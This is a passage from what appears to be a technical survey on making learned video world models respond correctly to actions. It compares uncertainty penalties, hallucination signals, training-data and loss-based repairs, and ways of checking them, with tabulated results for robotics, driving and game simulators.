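The term u estimates how wrong the model might be, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The value of u comes from the largest spread that any of several trained models predicts for the next state. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) also trains several models, but it ends the simulated episode with a large penalty if their predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold. If the uncertainty estimate never understates the true error, an agent cannot gain by exploiting the model's mistakes.

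Models that ignore actions can break that condition, because they can all be wrong in the same way. One example is the agent on a line whose expert always steps +1, modeled with the formula s′ = s + w·a + b from the earlier section on training data. Training moves w and b by equal amounts, so their difference stays at its starting value. If several models start with small random values of w and b (standard deviation 0.1), their predictions for a step of −1 have a standard deviation of only 0.14, but each is wrong by about 1. A threshold of 0.5 on their disagreement would rarely flag the action.

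Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for similar warning signs in a modern video simulator. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. One of the three kinds of hallucination they describe is a prediction that barely depends on the action, which they detect by shuffling the actions within a batch and checking whether the model's error changes. They also propose three signals that need no labels:

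- **Round-trip residual.** Decode the predicted vector into an image, encode the image again, and measure how far the vector has moved.
- **Flow instability.** Measure how much the model's estimate of the finished prediction shifts between the later denoising steps.
- **Variance between seeds.** Repeat the prediction with different noise and measure the spread.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the usual amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, all three correlated with rollout error.

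*MOReL* keeps an agent away from uncertain actions, but Hansen and Wang send it there to collect data. They roll out candidate action sequences in the simulator, pick the one with the highest predicted hallucination, and execute it in the real environment. Their model adapted to environments it had never seen with as few as 50 such trajectories. They also rebalanced the original training data so that every task counted equally, since the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Rebalancing doesn't add new actions to any task.

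Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their three signals could still miss a simulator that consistently predicts the usual future regardless of the action, because its images would decode cleanly and its predictions would agree across seeds. The shuffled-action test is still needed to detect this failure.

### When a wrong simulator is good enough

Poor predictions do not always lead to poor decisions. A planner that observes the real world after every step can correct its own errors. Take a gripper 10 cm to the left of the cup and a simulator that predicts a movement of w cm for each centimetre commanded, where the true figure is 1. The planner commands 10/w cm, looks again and replans:

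| Predicted movement per cm commanded (w) | First command | Position after one step | Position after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 cm | 5 cm short | 2.5 cm short |
| 0.8 | 12.5 cm | 2.5 cm too far | 0.6 cm short |
| 0.5 | 20 cm | 10 cm too far | 10 cm short |
| 0.4 | 25 cm | 15 cm too far | 22.5 cm short |

If the simulator responds w times as strongly as the real world, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 1/w, so the gripper reaches the cup whenever w is greater than 1/2. A simulator that exaggerates the action only slows the planner down, but one that responds too weakly can make the gripper swing back and forth. Replanning helps only with mistakes that the agent can undo, so it can't fix an overshoot that knocks the cup off the table.

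Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict one step ahead accurately, but the agent needs a model that leads to good decisions. In their experiments, a model's accuracy did not reliably predict the agent's reward. They were able to alter a model of a pole balanced on a cart so that control got worse while accuracy hardly changed. The mismatch also appears in AnyGoal, where planners did better on the cube task with the best image model than with predictors that received the true positions.

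Generated video can help a policy even when the simulator gets the consequences of actions wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that it may add visual variety, much as recolouring or cropping photographs does for an image classifier. A rise in a policy's success rate after training in a simulator therefore does not show that the simulator follows actions. To check where the improvement came from, researchers could train a second copy of the policy on the same number of clips from a simulator with its action input switched off. If that copy improves as much, the benefit did not come from correct consequences.

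### Wider action data

The most direct repair is to show the simulator what other actions do. Chen and colleagues trained each of the six simulators from their benchmark twice, for the same number of updates. The first version saw only expert demonstrations. The second also saw perturbed, transplanted, policy-chosen and random actions, with the true results from a physics simulator. The raw error is the average distance between the hands' generated and true paths:

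| Model | Raw error, expert data (m) | Raw error, wider data (m) | Change | Videos that pass the visual checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.0190 | 0.0127 | −33% | 87.1% → 88.8% |
| DreamDojo | 0.0210 | 0.0151 | −28% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| CtrlWorld | 0.0266 | 0.0210 | −21% | 95.8% → 97.0% |
| LingBotVA | 0.0473 | 0.0340 | −28% | 95.6% → 96.1% |
| Motus | 0.0548 | 0.0292 | −47% | 91.9% → 97.1% |
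| Cosmos3 | 0.0572 | 0.0419 | −27% | 82.5% → 85.1% |

All six models improved, which is strong evidence that the data matter whatever the architecture. However, the added training actions are the same kinds as the test actions, so the table doesn't show how the models would handle new kinds of actions.

For driving, nobody can safely record such actions on real roads. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, collected them in the CARLA simulator, where one program drove well and another chose its steering and speed at random. They mixed 88,000 clips from these drives with 85,000 real clips that had recorded paths and about 4 million from web video. They then tested the model on real drives from a dataset that it had not trained on, comparing the car's path in the generated video with the real path:

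| | Path error, path given to the model | Path error, no path given |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without CARLA clips | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| Trained with CARLA clips | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| Real video (error of the measure itself) | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Simulated clips clearly reduced the model's error on real roads. But the error fell by about as much when the model received no path (0.34) as when it received one (0.32), so part of the benefit probably comes from better modeling of how cars move in general. Non-expert paths had no true outcome to compare against, so the evidence there comes from people, who most often voted for ReSim as the model that followed the path best.

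Yang and colleagues also used the model to choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. The chosen paths scored 69.7 without the CARLA clips and 74.1 with them. Given the two policies' scores, these results imply that the model chose correctly in roughly 74% and 79% of scenes, respectively. The difference of about 14 scenes could be due to chance.

### Amplifying the action at sampling time

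Another repair strengthens a response that the simulator already has. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Vid2World*, hide each action from the model with a fixed probability during training, so that it learns to predict with and without the action. When they generate a video, they combine the two predictions:

ε = (1 + λ) · ε_with − λ · ε_without

Each ε is the model's estimate of the noise to remove. With λ = 0 this is ordinary generation, and a larger λ pushes the video further in the direction that the action suggests. In terms of probability, the model now samples the next frame x from

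p(x | h) · [ p(x | h, a) / p(x | h) ]^ω

where h is the history and ω grows in proportion to 1 + λ. In the example from the section on pretrained expectations, the opening image favours a successful grasp by 99 to 1 and the action favours failure by 10 to 1. With ω = 1, success still wins by about 10 to 1. With ω = 2, the action counts for 100 to 1 and the two outcomes are about equally likely. With ω = 3, failure wins by about 10 to 1.

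Amplifying the response has no effect if the model ignores the action, because the ratio in brackets is then 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power. If the response is already correct, amplifying it makes the probabilities wrong. For example, if a cup falls left 50% of the time on average and 60% of the time after a certain nudge, ω = 3 raises the 60% to 77%. That may be harmless in a game, but it would distort an estimate of how often a policy causes accidents.

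On robot videos, guidance improved FVD from 28.6 to 22.4 and PSNR from 23.4 to 23.9. The version without guidance was also never trained with hidden actions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Both scores measure visual quality on recorded actions, not how much better the model follows other actions. In the game Counter-Strike, Huang and colleagues found that the scores improved as λ rose and then worsened, because too much guidance made the images unnaturally sharp.

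### Changing what training rewards

Gan and colleagues built sensitivity into the training of ActSWM, their Minecraft simulator, with two extra terms in the loss. The first is a penalty whenever the futures predicted from the recorded actions and from all zeros are too similar:

max(0, cos(ẑₖ, ẑ⁰ₖ) − 0.7)

For the second, a small network must recover the action from two successive vectors. This network has random weights that never change, so the loss can fall only if the simulator makes the vectors more informative. Suppose that the network recovers actions a₁ and a₂ from vector pairs u₁ and u₂ with errors e₁ and e₂, and that its output changes at most L times as fast as its input. Then

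‖u₁ − u₂‖ ≥ (‖a₁ − a₂‖ − e₁ − e₂) / L

In other words, different actions must leave clearly different traces.

The first term requires the model's predictions for the recorded actions and for the zeros to differ, but it doesn't specify how. The recordings show the correct future only for the recorded actions, so the model can satisfy the term with a wrong prediction for the zeros. The term also penalizes the model for predicting similar futures when doing nothing would lead to much the same scene.

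In Minecraft, the planner succeeded in these numbers of attempts out of 20:

| Task | LeWM | ActSWM |
|---|---|---|
| Place a torch | 19 | 20 |
| Mine a stone block | 10 | 19 |
| Build a pillar | 11 | 17 |

The difference in mining is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), but the one in pillar building could be (p ≈ 0.08). For each task, the planner chose from a short menu of suitable moves, such as looking down while attacking. This limited menu may explain how LeWM, whose predictions hardly differed between recorded actions and zeros, succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts. Picking moves from the menu at random would have been a useful control.

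*CAER* keeps the ordinary loss but changes where it counts. Fang and colleagues run the model with and without the action on the same noisy video and measure how much the prediction for each patch changes. Patches that change more than average get more weight and the others get less, with the total held constant. They compared this with uniform weighting, using the same data and number of training steps:

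| Setting | Overall score, uniform → weighted | Accuracy of the path, uniform → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera control | 0.641 → 0.661 | 0.621 → 0.547 |
| LIBERO (simulated robot tasks) | 57.7 → 61.8 | 0.811 → 0.848 |
| RoboTwin (simulated two-armed robots) | 62.4 → 63.1 | 0.278 → 0.261 |

The overall score rose in all three settings, but path accuracy fell in two of them. The overall score averages many qualities, including image quality and consistency, so it can't show whether a repair improved action following.

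The method also depends on the model's own response to find the patches that matter. Where experts always act the same way, a well-fitted model makes the same prediction with and without the action. The method then measures no effect and gives that moment less weight, even though it might be when the gripper closes. The method therefore works best on data with varied actions.

### Training on the difference between two futures

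WorldSync, the repair proposed by Chen and colleagues, gives the model the true future for both actions. It takes two simulated recordings with the same starting image and different actions, A and B, and starts both predictions from the same random noise. The correct output for each is the noise minus the true video x. In the difference between the two outputs, v_A − v_B, the noise cancels, which gives the loss

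‖ (v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A) ‖²

The static background also cancels, so this term depends mainly on what the choice of action changed. It penalises the simulator when a cup should have moved and didn't, and when a cup moves differently between the two videos but shouldn't. An error that is the same in both videos does not affect the term, so the ordinary loss is still necessary.

WorldSync adds a second helper during training, a network that reads the video model's internal features and predicts how the robot's arms and grippers will move. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on ten tasks:

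| Training | Raw error (m) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data only | 0.0314 | 21.23 |
| Wider data | 0.0204 | 20.66 |
| Wider data and paired futures | 0.0176 | 21.05 |
| Wider data and motion network | 0.0172 | 21.30 |
| All three | 0.0138 | 22.33 |

Wider data accounts for over 60% of the improvement. The two extra losses account for the rest and also reverse the drop in PSNR. On the full benchmark, though, Cosmos-Predict2.5 with wider data and no special losses had a lower raw error (0.0127) than WorldSync (0.0176). The two models start from different video generators, so this comparison is not evidence against the losses.

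Chen and colleagues then used the simulator to improve robot policies. In each round, the policy practised in the simulator, filters discarded most of the generated rollouts, and the policy trained on the rest. For comparison, they did the same with CtrlWorld trained on expert data. These are the success rates, with 25 trials for each figure on the real robots:

| Task | Before | After CtrlWorld | After WorldSync |
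|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a bin (simulated) | 52% | 57% | 65% |
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

With 25 trials per task, the results on any single real task are inconclusive. Together, the four policies succeeded in 59 of 100 real trials before training, 61 after training with CtrlWorld and 78 after training with WorldSync. The 17-trial difference between CtrlWorld and WorldSync would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

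The reason for the gap is less certain, because WorldSync and CtrlWorld differ in their video generator, training data and losses, and Chen and colleagues did not include a CtrlWorld trained on wider data. Better action following is a plausible cause, since more of WorldSync's rollouts passed the filters for task progress and consistency with the action (553 of 3,000 in the first simulated round, compared with 452 for CtrlWorld). But more realistic or more varied images could also have contributed.

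### Rewarding believable consequences

WorldSync needs the true outcome of every added action. *DreamTrue* avoids this requirement by training the simulator on scores from a vision-language model. It shifts the end point of a recorded arm movement, generates several videos of the new movement, and scores them with the vision-language model. That model was trained on human annotations to spot faults in the robot, the objects and their interaction, such as a cup that rises after a missed grasp. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring videos more likely. For recorded actions, *DreamTrue* adds a reward for matching the real video, so that ordinary predictions don't deteriorate.

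Three people judged videos of 160 altered actions before and after this training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction faults | 48.1% | 6.3% |
| Object faults | 31.9% | 3.1% |
| Path score, altered actions (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| PSNR, recorded actions | 22.66 | 23.06 |

The drop in interaction faults, from 77 videos to 10, is far too large to be chance, and human judges confirmed it independently of the automatic judge. However, the developers made the test actions the same way as the training actions. Also, neither the automatic judge nor the human judges can tell whether a believable outcome is the right one.

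Another test in *DreamTrue* does use true outcomes. On the 240 action sequences mentioned earlier, the model's success rates differed from those in a physics simulator by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline simulator. This is good evidence about the finished model, but it can't show how much the post-training contributed, because the comparison didn't include the version without it.

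### Checking a repair

A repaired simulator may have learned to pass the test that its developers used to repair it, so the test needs kinds of action that the training left out. For the gripper, developers could train on shifted grasps and random movements, then test on transplanted grasps and a new policy's actions. Holding out a random tenth of the shifted grasps would be a much weaker test, because those grasps closely resemble the ones used in training.

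The measure should be new as well:

| Repair | What it optimises or amplifies | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| ActSWM | A difference between recorded actions and zeros | The true result of a third action |
| CAER | Patches that respond to the action | The movement of the object after off-expert actions |
| WorldSync | The correct difference between paired futures | Outcomes of kinds of action missing from the pairs |
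| DreamTrue | Videos without visible faults | True outcomes from matched replay |
| Guidance | The existing response to the action | How often each outcome occurs over many replays |

Gan and colleagues ran one such check on ActSWM. They used a planner to infer which keys a player had pressed in recordings of three other games, by searching for the actions whose predicted future matched the real one. The share of key presses recovered rose from 5% to 76% in Grand Theft Auto V and from 36% to 39% in Counter-Strike 2, but fell from 58% to 27% in Apex Legends. These figures are rough because there were only 15 short recordings per game, but they give a more mixed picture than the large gap between recorded actions and zeros that the training aimed for.

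Developers should also check whether the repair has made ordinary predictions less accurate, since ActSWM was somewhat less accurate on recorded actions than the best LeWM variant. They should run the old tests on the same starting images before and after the repair and compare each pair of results. If they add data, the comparison model should train for the same length of time on the same number of recordings, as in the experiment that added noise to an expert's actions.

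The retest should also include good actions. The driving model trained on accident videos showed more of the real crashes than Vista did, but also more crashes that never happened. A gripper simulator repaired with many failed grasps could likewise start to show cups falling from sound grasps, and a policy trained in it would learn to avoid grasps that work.
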